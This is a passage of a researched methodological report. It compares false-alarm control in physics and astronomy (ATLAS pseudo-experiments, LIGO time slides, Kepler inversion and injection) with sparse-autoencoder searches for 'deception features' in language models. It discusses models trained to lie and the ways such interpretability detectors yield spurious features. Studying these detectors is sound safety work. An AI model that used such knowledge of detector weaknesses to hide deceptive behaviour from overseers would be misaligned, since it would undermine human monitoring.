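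GAME tested how well experimenters judged data by eye. Physicists now test whole automated searches the same way, using simulated datasets called pseudo-experiments. At the Tevatron, an earlier American collider, the CDF team sorted collisions into 399 groups by the particles they produced and scanned 5,036 mass distributions for bumps. The team then ran the same scan on simulated background and recorded the strongest bump in each simulation. The global p-value is the share of simulations whose strongest bump is at least as significant as the strongest bump in the real data. In its own general search, CMS uses about 100,000 pseudo-experiments per distribution to correct for the scan within that distribution, and a second set to correct for the number of distributions.

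*A strategy for a general search for new phenomena* (2018) describes how ATLAS measures its false alarms. The team divided its 2015 data into 704 classes and kept 686 for the statistical analysis. In each class, an algorithm tried every unbroken range of two mass histograms (518,320 ranges across all classes, before quality cuts) and selected the one that differed most from the known physics. The team also ran pseudo-experiments, in which it replaced the real counts with random ones drawn from the simulated background and ran the algorithm again.

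In one of the two scans, about 15% of pseudo-experiments had at least one class with a local p-value below 0.0001. If each class had been a single test, the figure would have been about 7%. Trying huge numbers of ranges only about doubled the false alarms, partly because the ranges overlap heavily. The simulations avoided the errors of a Bonferroni correction for every range, which would have been far too strict, and of a correction for 686 tests, which would have been too weak.

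ATLAS would follow up the strongest deviation only if fewer than 5% of pseudo-experiments had one at least as strong. It applied the same 5% rule to the second and third strongest, so that a few moderate deviations could also trigger a follow-up. With three rules and two scans, the chance of at least one false trigger is higher than 5%. The strongest deviation in the real data had a local p-value of 0.0027, much too high to trigger a follow-up.

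The method depends on an accurate simulation. The ATLAS team varied 35 sources of experimental uncertainty in its pseudo-experiments, rescaled some of the simulated background to match the data, and dropped eight classes in which the detector often mistakes other particles for electrons, because the team could not simulate those mistakes well. An error in the simulation would look like a discovery, however many pseudo-experiments the team ran.

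### Shifting one detector's clock

LIGO, a pair of detectors in Washington state and Louisiana, measures the tiny changes in length that passing gravitational waves cause. Its noise is too irregular to predict from a formula, and LIGO can't record noise alone, as a camera does in a dark frame, because nothing can shield a detector from gravitational waves. *GW150914* (Abbott, Abbott and colleagues, 2016) explains how LIGO measured the background for its first detection, on September 14, 2015.

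A real gravitational wave reaches the two sites within 10 milliseconds of each other. The search compared the data with about 250,000 calculated waveforms and kept a match only if the same waveform matched at both sites within 15 milliseconds. To find out how often noise alone would do this, the team shifted one detector's timestamps by 0.1 seconds and searched again. A real wave no longer lines up with itself after such a shift, so the coincidences that remain are accidents. The team then repeated the search with other multiples of 0.1 seconds. Sixteen days of data allow about 14 million such shifts, and each one provides another 16 days of background, for a total of 608,000 years.

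No accident in all that time was as strong as the September event. The chance of at least one such accident during the real search is

$$P = 1 - e^{-T(1+n)/T_b},$$

where $T$ is the 16 days of the search, $T_b$ is the 608,000 years of background, and $n$ is the number of background events at least as strong as the candidate. Adding one to $n$ keeps the estimate above zero when $n$ is zero. The result is $7\times10^{-8}$. The team had split the search into three classes of waveform, so it multiplied by a trial factor of three and reported a probability below $2\times10^{-7}$, or more than 5.1 sigma. In terms of time, that is less than one false alarm in 203,000 years.

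This is only an upper limit. The amount of background grows with the square of the observing time, because a longer run allows more shifts and each shift covers more data. With about three times as much data, *Binary Black Hole Mergers in the first Advanced LIGO Observing Run* (2016) lowered the limit by a factor of about eight, to one false alarm in 1.7 million years.

The same method showed that a weaker candidate, from October 12, was much less convincing. Noise produced something as strong about once every 2.3 years, so the chance of a false alarm during the search was about 2%. The team did not claim it as a detection. The team had chosen its settings using data from before the search and froze them when the September event appeared, so nobody could adjust the search to favour that event.

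Time slides can't measure noise that reaches both detectors together, because shifting one detector's data removes the coincidence, just as it does for a real wave. LIGO uses other sensors at each site to detect such noise. False alarms are also far more common for some kinds of signal than for others. *Observing gravitational-wave transient GW150914 with minimal assumptions* (2016) describes a second search for the same event, which put signals resembling a common type of short glitch in a separate class. Strong false alarms in that class occurred about once a century. They were more than a hundred times rarer in the next class, where candidates were not compared against the glitches.

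### Turning starlight upside down

The Kepler space telescope watched about 200,000 stars over four years for transits, the slight, regular dimming of a star when a planet passes in front of it. The mission's planners set its detection threshold with the same kind of calculation as the Bonferroni correction. According to *Transiting Exoplanet Yields for the Roman Galactic Bulge Time Domain Survey* (2023), they expected to observe about 100,000 stars and run the equivalent of 17 million independent tests on each, or 1.7 trillion in total. They chose a threshold of 7.1 sigma so that they would expect one false alarm in the whole mission.

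That calculation assumed well-behaved random noise, and the real noise was much worse. *Detection of Potential Transit Signals in the First Twelve Quarters of Kepler* (2012) reports that after three years, 115,645 of about 192,000 stars had at least one signal above 7.1 sigma. Further tests rejected many of these signals. Starspots, cosmic rays and small changes in focus can produce dips in brightness. The spacecraft also rolled every 90 days, which put some stars on a noisy part of the camera once a year and created a large group of false planets with periods of about 372 days.

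A slightly higher threshold would have been enough for some stars. *Kepler Data Validation I* (2018) uses the measured noise in two example cases to calculate that thresholds of 7.3 and 7.6 sigma would give the false-alarm rate the planners had intended at 7.1 sigma. But no single adjustment worked for every star and every kind of noise, so the Kepler team also tested its search on data with the planets removed.

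Thompson, Coughlin and colleagues (2017) made two such datasets for *Planetary Candidates Observed by Kepler. VIII. A Fully Automated Catalog*. They made the first by inverting each star's brightness record, which turned dips into bumps. The search looks only for dips, so it should no longer find planets, but noise that goes up and down equally can still cause false detections. They made the second by putting the years of data in the order four, three, two, one. This broke up the regular spacing of transits but kept each season in its place, which preserved noise that returned every year.

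Neither null control fully reproduced the noise. A cosmic-ray hit causes a sudden drop in a pixel's sensitivity, which no longer looks like a transit when inverted. Scrambling made the noisy seasons less likely to fall exactly one year apart. The team combined the two sets because together they resembled the real false alarms better than either did alone. It also removed stars with known planets or eclipsing companions. Inverted eclipses are easy to reject, so including many of them would have made the search look more reliable than it was.

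The search of the real data produced 32,534 signals, and a program called the Robovetter accepted 4,034 of them as planet candidates. To estimate how many of those were noise, let $E$ be the share of false alarms in the null datasets that the Robovetter rejected. If it rejected $N_{FP}$ signals in the real data, there were about $N_{FP}/E$ false alarms to begin with, and $N_{FP}(1-E)/E$ of them got through. Dividing by the number of accepted candidates, $N_{PC}$, gives the false share, so the reliability of the list is

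$$R = 1 - \frac{N_{FP}}{N_{PC}}\left(\frac{1-E}{E}\right).$$

Suppose the program rejects 10,000 signals, accepts 200, and catches 99% of false alarms. About 101 false alarms get through, making up half of the accepted signals. If it catches 99.5%, they make up only a quarter. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how closely the null data resemble the real noise. Thompson and colleagues compared why the Robovetter rejected signals in the real and null data, and found differences as large as 40% in some period ranges.

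The catalogue was more than 98% reliable for planets with periods under 100 days, but 50.5% reliable for weak signals with periods of 200 to 500 days around roughly Sun-like stars. That longer range includes planets with a year like Earth's, which were among the mission's main targets.

These figures cover only false alarms caused by noise. Two stars that eclipse each other cause a real, repeating dip in brightness that doesn't come from a planet, much as a confound causes a real match that isn't deception. Inversion and scrambling don't measure how many eclipsing stars remain on the list. The Robovetter tested for them separately, for example by checking whether alternate dips had different depths and whether the dimming came from a neighbouring star.

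### Measuring what a search misses

A search can avoid false alarms by reporting almost nothing, so these fields also measure how many real signals they miss. *Measuring Transit Signal Recovery in the Kepler Pipeline IV* (2020) describes how the Kepler team added an artificial transit to the pixel data of each of 146,294 stars and ran the search as usual. The share of artificial transits that the search recovers is its completeness. The team made many of them match small planets with long orbital periods, because those are the hardest to find.

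A completeness estimate also has to cover every stage of the search. For the weak, long-period signals whose reliability was 50.5%, Thompson and colleagues found that the Robovetter kept 76.7% of the injected planets that the earlier stages had detected. The search as a whole lost more, because the earlier stages also missed some planets. The team used both the injected planets and the null data to set the Robovetter's thresholds, and accepted losing some real planets to remove more noise.

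ATLAS tested its general search on a known process, the production of a W and a Z boson together. The physicists removed this process from the simulated background so that it would appear as an unexplained signal. In the more sensitive of the two scans, about 80% of pseudo-experiments then triggered a follow-up. The real data did too, so the search would probably have discovered the process if nobody had known about it.

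An injection test covers only the kind of signal researchers inject. Kepler's artificial transits, for example, left out some effects of a planet crossing a star with an uneven surface.

### Screening, then confirming

ATLAS did not intend to announce a discovery from its general search alone. If a deviation had passed the 5% rule, they would first have studied the background in that region more carefully, using the same data. If the deviation had survived, they would have fixed the region and tested it on a new dataset of similar or larger size. The second test involves one region or a few, so it needs almost no look-elsewhere correction.

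Grosso and colleagues recommend that a screening search flag anything above three sigma, after correcting for the size of the search, and that a follow-up on fresh data require five. A false lead at the screening stage creates some extra work, so the first threshold depends mostly on how much follow-up a team can do. They add that a screening method must give some idea why it flagged something, or the team will waste its follow-up on faults in the background model.

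*Science Merit Function for the KEPLER Mission* (2020) reports that false signals from the Kepler telescope wasted so much of the effort available for confirming planets that astronomers often followed up only signals well above seven sigma.

Screening and confirmation would suit a feature search well. Suppose a researcher searches 34 million features, picks 20 candidates, and tests them on new transcripts. A Bonferroni correction for 20 tests requires 2.8 sigma per feature, compared with 5.9 for all 34 million. At the lower threshold, detecting an effect of a given size takes less than a quarter as many transcripts. The new transcripts should come from a different source, so that they don't share the original prompts' confounds.

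### Counterparts for feature searches

Most of these practices have a possible counterpart in a search of sparse-autoencoder features.

| Practice | Possible counterpart | What it would measure | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark frame | Shuffled labels on the transcripts, or a model with randomised weights | Matches that appear without the concept | Shuffling removes confounds too, and a randomised model lacks all learned concepts |
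| Flat field | Each feature's firing rate on ordinary text | How easily the feature fires | The rate depends on the type of text |
| Hot-pixel mask | A list of features that fire on nearly everything | Features to leave out | Such a feature's strength may still carry information |
| Pseudo-experiments | The whole search, rerun many times with shuffled labels | The global p-value | Choices made by hand are hard to rerun |
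| GAME | The real shortlist, hidden among shortlists from shuffled searches | Whether a reader can pick it out | Readers may disagree |
| Time slides | Labels shifted along the text | Accidental overlap between a feature and the labelled passages | A topic may last longer than the shift |
| Inversion and scrambling | Several null controls with different flaws | The false share of a shortlist | All of them may miss the same confound |
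| Injection | Concepts planted in a model | The share of real features that the search misses | Planted concepts may be easier to find |

The equivalent of a flat-field correction is to divide a feature's firing rate on deceptive transcripts by its rate on ordinary ones. Suppose one feature fires on 50% of deceptive transcripts and 40% of ordinary ones, while another fires on 5% and 0.1%. The first feature ranks higher by firing rate on deceptive transcripts, but the second ranks higher after the division, with a ratio of 50 compared with 1.25. Measuring a rate of 0.1% well takes many thousands of ordinary transcripts, because the feature would be expected to fire on only one in a thousand. A rate measured on web pages may also be wrong for conversations with a chatbot.

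Shifted labels are useful because neighbouring tokens are not independent. For example, a transcript of 10,000 tokens might contain one deceptive passage of 500 tokens, and a feature might fire on every token in a 500-token stretch, half of which falls inside that passage. If a researcher shuffles the token labels individually, the expected overlap is 25 tokens, and the real overlap of 250 appears to be more than 40 sigma above chance. If the researcher instead slides the whole block of labels along the text, wrapping around at the end, about 5% of the possible positions give an overlap at least that large, so this single coincidence between two passages has a p-value of about 0.05.

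Planted concepts would make it easier to interpret a search that finds nothing. A researcher could train ten models, each to lie about a different subject, and count how many of the lies the search detects. If it detects only two, its failure to find a deception feature in another model is weak evidence that the model has none.

The dark frame is the hardest practice to copy. An astronomer takes one with the shutter closed, which removes the starlight but leaves the camera's own signal, and then subtracts it from the image. To do the same for deception, a researcher would need text that matches deceptive text in everything except the deception, and nobody knows how to write it. The sentence "The shipment arrived on Tuesday" can be an honest report or a lie. For it to be a lie, something earlier in the transcript has to establish that the shipment never came, and a feature may respond to that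 context instead of the deception. Shuffling the labels doesn't solve this, because it mixes honest and deceptive transcripts in both groups. Differences in topic and wording then average out along with the deception, so the null control contains none of the false alarms that those differences cause.

LIGO and Kepler could estimate their false alarm rates without blocking real signals because they knew what those signals had to look like. A gravitational wave must arrive at the two LIGO detectors within 10 milliseconds of each other, and a transiting planet must cause dips in a star's light at regular intervals. Shifting one detector's data in time breaks the coincidence, and inverting the light curve turns the dips into rises, but both leave most of the noise intact. Researchers know of no property shared by all deceptive passages that they could remove without changing anything else in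 the text.

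## Experiments with random networks and random dictionaries

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge the people's emotions. The standard analysis of the time tested many locations in the salmon's brain without correcting for their number, and found some whose activity seemed to track the emotional content of the photographs. The salmon served as a null control because a dead brain can't respond to photographs.

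*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a position paper from December 2025 that was revised in November 2026, describes a similar experiment on BERT, an early language model. The team replaced all of BERT's weights with random numbers, so the network had learned nothing, and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. They broke each layer's activations into principal components (the directions along which the activations vary most) and checked whether each component correlated with the sentence being positive or negative. Some components had p-values below 0.05, which is unsurprising because a correlation of about 0.11 is enough with 300 sentences. The team does not expect these weak correlations to survive a Bonferroni or Benjamini-Hochberg correction.

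The team also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the activations, and it predicted sentiment better than guessing. This result is harder to dismiss as a fluke because, unlike the salmon's brain, which had no information about the photographs, a random network still receives the review and gives each word a consistent, if arbitrary, pattern of activity. A probe can learn that the pattern for "terrible" goes with bad reviews, which is also true of new reviews.

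### Comparing a network with random versions of itself

The paper therefore recommends comparing a trained network with random networks of the same design, instead of with random guessing. A researcher runs the method on the real network and gets a score $T$, then runs it on $B$ random versions and gets scores $T_1, \dots, T_B$. The p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + (\text{number of random versions with } T_b \ge T)}{B+1}.$$

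Adding one keeps the p-value above zero, as in LIGO's formula for false alarms. With 20 random versions, the lowest possible p-value is about 0.048, and with 100 it is about 0.0099.

The team tried this with 100 random versions on three tasks. For sentiment, probes on every layer of the trained BERT easily beat guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random versions. The gap did grow in later layers. For parts of speech (labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on), only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random versions. The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using a small model, Pythia-160m. Here the team kept the learned embeddings (the vectors the model assigns to tokens before the first layer) and randomised the later layers. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation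 in location. Passing them through random layers lowered this to about 38%, whereas the trained layers raised it slightly. By the last layers, the trained model scored about 25 standard deviations above the random ones, so the test can detect learning.

Repeating a search for deception features on a random network would catch some confounds as well as chance findings. If the deceptive transcripts contain the word "secret" more often, the search can find that difference in a random network too. This control would miss confounds that a network has to learn to recognise, such as an evasive tone.

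The formula is impractical for testing each feature separately, because reaching the Bonferroni threshold for 34 million features would take about 680 million random networks. But if $T$ is the best score in the whole search, 20 random networks are enough for a global test at the 5% level. Each random network would normally need its own SAE, which takes a lot of compute to train. The paper lists controls that take less compute because they need no retraining, such as shuffling the labels or applying a random rotation to one layer's activations.

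*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also makes a broader proposal, to treat every explanation of a network as a statistical estimate. A researcher would choose a set of questions $q$ about the network, a class of possible explanations, and a measure of error $D$. The quality of an explanation $e$ is then its average error:

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_q\left[D(\text{true answer to } q,\; \text{prediction of } e)\right]$$

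The researcher should report how large this error is, how uncertain the estimate is, and whether other explanations do equally well. Even with unlimited data, several explanations can fit equally well. Suppose a network copies an input bit to two places, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. An explanation based only on A predicts every output correctly, and so does one based only on B. Watching the network run can't distinguish them, but forcing A to 1 when the input is 0 can, because the output changes to 1 and the explanation based only on B doesn't predict this.

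Several features may track deception equally well, in which case reporting one as "the deception feature" is misleading. The paper exempts exploratory work that only generates hypotheses, which could include a shortlist of features but not a claim that one of them detects deception.

### SAEs trained on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this kind of control on SAEs. They used the Pythia family of language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on five versions of each:

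- the ordinary trained model
- a model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance, including the embeddings
- the same, but with the trained embeddings left in place
- the model as it was before any training
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that the same word looked different every time

The last version was a control in which labels should fail, because nothing in the activations corresponds consistently to the text.

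For each SAE, Heap and colleagues sampled 100 features and had a language model label them. A scoring model then used each label to judge whether the tokens marked in a passage were the ones on which the feature fired. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. The usual measures of how well an SAE reconstructs activations were also broadly similar for trained and randomised versions. The gap in label scores was wider in the smallest models, and Bricken and colleagues had also found a clear gap in a one-layer model in 2023.

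One measure did separate them. Heap and colleagues took the passages that activated each feature most and calculated $p_t$, the share of the feature's total activity that fell on token $t$. They then computed the entropy of these shares:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

A feature that fires only on the word "span" has an entropy of zero, and one that spreads its activity evenly over 16 words has an entropy of four bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In the randomised models, it was usually lower and did not rise in this way. High entropy is not enough to show that a feature is meaningful, though, because the noise control had high entropy too.

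Some interpretability researchers replied that these results are valid but partly due to the automatic labelling pipeline. A feature that fires on a single word is the easiest kind to label, since "fires on the word 'span'" predicts its activity almost perfectly. If an SAE on a random network learns mostly such features, it will get high scores without having found anything interesting. The entropy results support this reply, as does the 2023 experiment in which Bricken and colleagues looked through the features of a randomised one-layer model and could make little sense of any except the single-word ones.

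The reply defends SAEs well, and Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models. But it doesn't justify using label scores as evidence for a danger feature. An SAE on a random network could easily contain a feature that fires on the word "deceive", with the label "words about deception" and an excellent score. The score measures how well the label predicts the feature's activity on the test passages, so a high score doesn't show that the model has a concept of deception.

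Heap and colleagues suggest that these features might come from the text itself. Suppose the input to a layer is already a sum of a few active directions, $x = Dz$, where $z$ is mostly zeros. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$, which changes the directions but keeps the same sparse $z$. An SAE can then recover $z$ even though the network has done nothing useful. In toy experiments, small random networks also seemed to make their inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open which of these effects explains their main result.

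### Random dictionaries on a trained network

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a paper at the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE instead. An SAE has an encoder, which calculates how strongly each feature fires, and a decoder, which holds the feature directions. The team compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted kinds:

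- With a **frozen decoder**, the directions are random and never change. Training can only adjust when each feature fires.
- With a **soft-frozen decoder**, each direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting point has to stay at 0.8 or above.
- With a **frozen encoder**, the weights that determine what each feature responds to are random. Training adjusts only the firing thresholds and the decoder.

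Most of the experiments used SAEs with 73,728 features on one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google. The best restricted SAE scored 0.87 for interpretability (how accurately labels predicted where features fire), compared with 0.90 for a fully trained one. The other scores for one common type of SAE are below.

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
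| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces. Causal editing tests whether changing features can alter one fact without altering others. For example, an edit might change the model's output for the country Paris is in to Japan, while its output for the language spoken in Paris stays French.

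Sparse probing is the score closest to a search for danger features. For each concept, such as a topic or a programming language, the test picks the feature whose average activity differs most between examples with and without the concept, then measures how well that feature alone classifies the examples. Guessing scores 0.50. The best of 73,728 random directions scored 0.69, nearly as good as the best trained feature. Korznikov and colleagues say that in a dictionary this large, some features are bound to correlate with a concept by chance.

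"Chance" here means luck in the choice of directions, not in the choice of prompts. The trained model's activations contain information about the concept, and some random directions happen to pick up part of it. Such a match would usually repeat on new text, so even a very strict p-value threshold wouldn't remove it. So a researcher who finds a feature that separates deceptive from honest transcripts with 69% accuracy should check how well the best feature in a frozen dictionary does before crediting the SAE with finding anything.

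The paper's summary says that the restricted SAEs "match" trained ones, which overstates the results. It compares trained SAEs with whichever restricted kind did best on each measure, and no single kind did well on all of them. The frozen decoder scored 0.69 on probing but only 0.55 on causal editing. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features had interpretability scores above 0.7. In the paper's own significance tests, which covered two types of SAE and three model layers, trained SAEs were significantly better than restricted ones in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing, and 20 of 30 for causal editing. Each comparison used only three training runs, so a failure to reach significance is weak evidence that two SAEs are equally good. The probing gap was larger on a later layer of Gemma, 0.81 against 0.76.

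The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that any given direction has a chance below $10^{-315}$ of lying within the permitted distance of one of the 73,728 starting points, so the soft-frozen features almost certainly can't point exactly at a real concept. But they can point partly towards one. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of about 0.6 to almost any other direction, far above the 0.02 or so that is typical for two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions. When the team raised the minimum similarity to the starting point from 0.8 to 0.95, which reduces that 0.6 to about 0.3, the probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the causal editing score from 0.73 to 0.68.

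### How many real features an SAE finds

A real model's true features are unknown, so a dictionary can't be checked against them. Korznikov and colleagues therefore made artificial activations from 3,200 known features. Each feature was a random direction in 100 dimensions, and about 20 were active at a time. They trained four types of SAE on this data, each with 3,200 features. They counted a true feature as recovered if some learned direction closely matched it.

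When all the true features were equally common, an SAE type called TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost no features. BatchTopK, for example, recovered three out of 3,200. In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four types explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common ones.

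This test may be harder than the real problem because its features are more crowded, with 20 active in 100 dimensions, whereas the SAEs on Gemma used about 160 in 2,304. TopK's advantage also did not carry over to the real model, where restricted TopK SAEs again did nearly as well as trained ones. But the test does show that an SAE can reconstruct its input well while missing almost every rare feature, and a feature for a model hiding its aims would probably be rare.

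Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more optimistic. They assume that a model's activations really are sums of a few "atomic" features from a fixed list, and they prove that, under certain conditions, an SAE too small to hold the whole list still recovers the most common ones. Let $p_i$ be how often atomic feature $i$ is active, and let $T(m)$ be the combined frequency of all features except the $m$ most common. An SAE with $m$ features recovers feature $i$ if

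$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

for some constant $C$. If the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature falls off as $i^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ above 1, then $T(m)$ falls off as $m^{1-\alpha}$, and the guarantee covers roughly the first $m^{1-1/\alpha}$ features. For $\alpha = 2$, a dictionary 100 times larger has a guaranteed list only ten times longer. SAEs recovered many more than this in simulations.

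The theory predicts that different SAEs should share many features. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. About 70% of the features in the 4,096-feature SAEs had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 features. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features. Principal components, used for comparison, usually had almost no overlap and never more than 15%.

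The theory also predicts that large enough SAEs will have both broad and narrow features. If a broad feature splits up in a larger SAE, as the "San Francisco" feature did in Claude 3 Sonnet, it should return in a still larger one. Peng and colleagues found cases of this, such as a feature for words beginning with "a". The broad features no longer went missing when they let more features fire at once in the smaller SAEs, so splitting may come mostly from too strict a limit on active features.

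A frozen dictionary would fail this kind of test, because Peng and colleagues counted two directions as a match only if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7, and independent random directions in thousands of dimensions essentially never come that close. Shared features are therefore better evidence than high label scores that an SAE has found something real. However, Peng and colleagues studied embedding models, so their results may not hold for chatbots. They also found that common features were more likely to persist than rare ones. Both this result and the artificial test by Korznikov and colleagues suggest that rare features are the least reliable.

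*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares SAEs trained on the same data and the same model, Llama 3 8B, with only the random seed for the starting weights changed. In SAEs with 131,000 features, only 30% of the features were shared between runs. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up the activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses. Still, 30% is more than chance would produce. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that trained SAEs work mostly by making small adjustments to random directions. If that were true of every feature, runs with different starting directions would share almost none.

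In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each feature is to reappear in a new training run. The stable features were mainly responsible for reconstructing activations and preserving the model's predictions. Most unstable features responded to rare details of wording, and each had little effect. But groups of unstable features often covered the same small region of activation space in every run, though each run divided it differently. A deception feature that disappears when the SAE is retrained may therefore be an arbitrary piece of a real structure in the activations.

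Retraining with a new seed is a useful check on a danger feature, but it can't show that the label is right, because a feature for dialogue would probably reappear in every run too.

### Searching neurons instead

A researcher could avoid these problems by not using a dictionary at all. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) argues that a network's own neurons are much easier to understand than most of the field believes. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped produce some of the early evidence that neurons mix unrelated concepts, but now argues that researchers misread it. In one old image model, for example, almost no neurons in the last layer were interpretable, but 99–100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture.

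For language models, the essay gives preliminary estimates from Qwen3-32B, counting the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately. By these estimates, about 90% of sides have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and warns that the numbers depend on the threshold below which activations are ignored.

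Arora, Wu and colleagues provide some independent support in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They traced which parts of a model produce a given behaviour and found that explanations built from neurons were as sparse as those built from SAE features. Transcoders are a relative of SAEs that imitate a layer's computation, and according to *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), many of their features are "neurons in disguise".

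Searching neurons instead of SAE features would remove the error that comes from the dictionary. Neurons don't depend on an SAE's random seed, size or sparsity setting, and using them directly avoids losing information in reconstruction. But the search would still be large. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists 239,616 neurons in Gemma-2-2B, or 479,232 sides. The Bonferroni threshold for that many tests is 5.2 sigma. Searching a dictionary of 73,728 features at each of the model's 26 layers would require 5.4 sigma, so switching to neurons reduces the data needed by only about 9%.

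The advantage of having fewer candidates to test disappears if the concept is spread over several neurons. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) looks for groups of neurons that work together across recurring behaviours. Gemma-2-2B has about 29 billion possible pairs of neurons, and testing all of them would raise the threshold to about 7 sigma. Searching neurons also doesn't make confounds easier to rule out.

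### From whole dictionaries to one feature

Most of these experiments test a method or a dictionary by averaging over many features. A restricted SAE scored 0.87 on interpretability, so a high average score is not good evidence that training found real concepts. But neither this result nor a high average shows whether a particular feature is real, because a poor dictionary can contain a few excellent features and a good one can contain false ones.

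To test one named feature, a researcher has to repeat the original search in frozen random dictionaries. Suppose the best feature in a trained dictionary separates deceptive from honest transcripts with 95% accuracy, while the best features in 20 frozen dictionaries never exceed 75%. Random directions then can't explain the feature's accuracy. But a feature that responds to fiction about liars, rather than to deception itself, could still pass this test.

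*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) describes a control of this kind for a feature search. The researchers used models trained to have a known quirk, ranked each model's features by how strongly they fired, kept up to 150, and had a judge determine what share of them related to the quirk. To find out how high this share would be by chance, they applied the judge for one quirk to models with a different quirk. This gave only seven control scores for each measurement, and the estimated noise levels were unreliable. Some were above every control score, and others were below several. By the formula in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, seven controls cannot give a p-value below 1/8, and reaching 0.05 would take at least 19.

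## Feature selection with a guaranteed error rate

Random dictionaries and shuffled labels show how strong a false match can be. A researcher who wants to publish a list of features also needs a limit on how many are false. The Bonferroni correction provides one but requires a lot of data, and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure relies on an assumption about dependence that features may not meet. Researchers have recently tried several alternatives on SAE features.

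### Choosing on one half and testing on the other

Grosso and colleagues describe the look-elsewhere effect as one case of the general problem of using the same data to choose what to test and then to test it. The simplest way to avoid this is data splitting, in which a researcher randomly divides the transcripts into two halves, searches one half for candidate features, and tests only those candidates on the other. Because the second half played no part in the choice, the correction for multiple testing has to cover only the candidates.

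With 20 candidates, the threshold falls from 5.9 sigma to 2.8 sigma (a p-value of 0.0025). The feature in the earlier example, which fires in 10% of deceptive transcripts and 2% of honest ones, then needs about 140 transcripts of each kind to reach it instead of 620.

But those 140 are only enough for the test, and the feature has to get onto the shortlist first. Suppose the researcher has 620 transcripts of each kind and splits them into halves of 310. The feature's expected score in the first half is about 4.2 sigma. Around 450 of 34 million unrelated features would score at least that well by chance, so the real one would probably miss a shortlist of 20. A shortlist of 450 gives it an even chance of getting in, but raises the threshold in the second half to 3.7 sigma, so its overall chance of being discovered is about 35%. Testing all 34 million features on all the transcripts would give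 it a 50% chance.

Splitting the data between search and test saves data mainly when the search can use material that is easier to get. A researcher could look for candidates in thousands of stories about liars written by a language model, and keep the confirmed cases of deception for the test. Splitting also lets the researcher choose features by any method, such as reading labels, trying ten sets of prompts or following a hunch, which would be hard to count in a Bonferroni correction. Near-copies of a scenario have to go in the same half, though, or the test will partly repeat the search. A feature that tracks a confound present in both halves will still pass the test.

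*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (2025) applies this approach to find properties of a text that predict an outcome, such as whether readers click on a headline. The method trains an SAE on embeddings of the texts, then fits a regression that predicts the outcome from the features. The regression includes a penalty that sets most coefficients to zero, adjusted so that exactly 20 features remain. A language model labels these 20 features, and another model marks which held-out texts fit each label. The final test is whether those marks predict the outcome with a p-value below 0.0025.

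Across headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in the US Congress, 45 of 60 labels passed, compared with between 20 and 24 for each of three rival methods that didn't use SAEs. In a larger run on the speeches, 33 of 100 labels predicted the speaker's party. To check directly for one kind of confound, the researchers accounted for phrases that an earlier study had linked to each party, and 28 of the 33 labels still predicted party.

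The held-out test uses only the feature's label. This makes it stricter than a test of the feature itself, because a real feature with a misleading label should fail. It would suit a search for danger features, where people tend to act on the label. But an accurate label can also fail if it repeats the content of another, because all 20 labels go into one regression.

Other studies find features on one part of their data and measure the features' effects on another. Guo and colleagues chose features using 7,063 prompts, with a Benjamini-Hochberg correction within each task, then measured the effect of changing those features on another 1,755 prompts. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* uses 60% of its 1,200 sequences to train the SAE, 20% to decide which concept a feature represents, and 20% to test the feature's effect.

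The same paper illustrates why a score needs checking on fresh data. The score divides a token's frequency where the feature fires by its frequency in the whole text. If the feature fires on every occurrence of a rare token, the score equals the total number of tokens divided by the number of times the feature fired. The score is then the same whether the token occurred once or fifty times, so a single coincidence can produce a top score.

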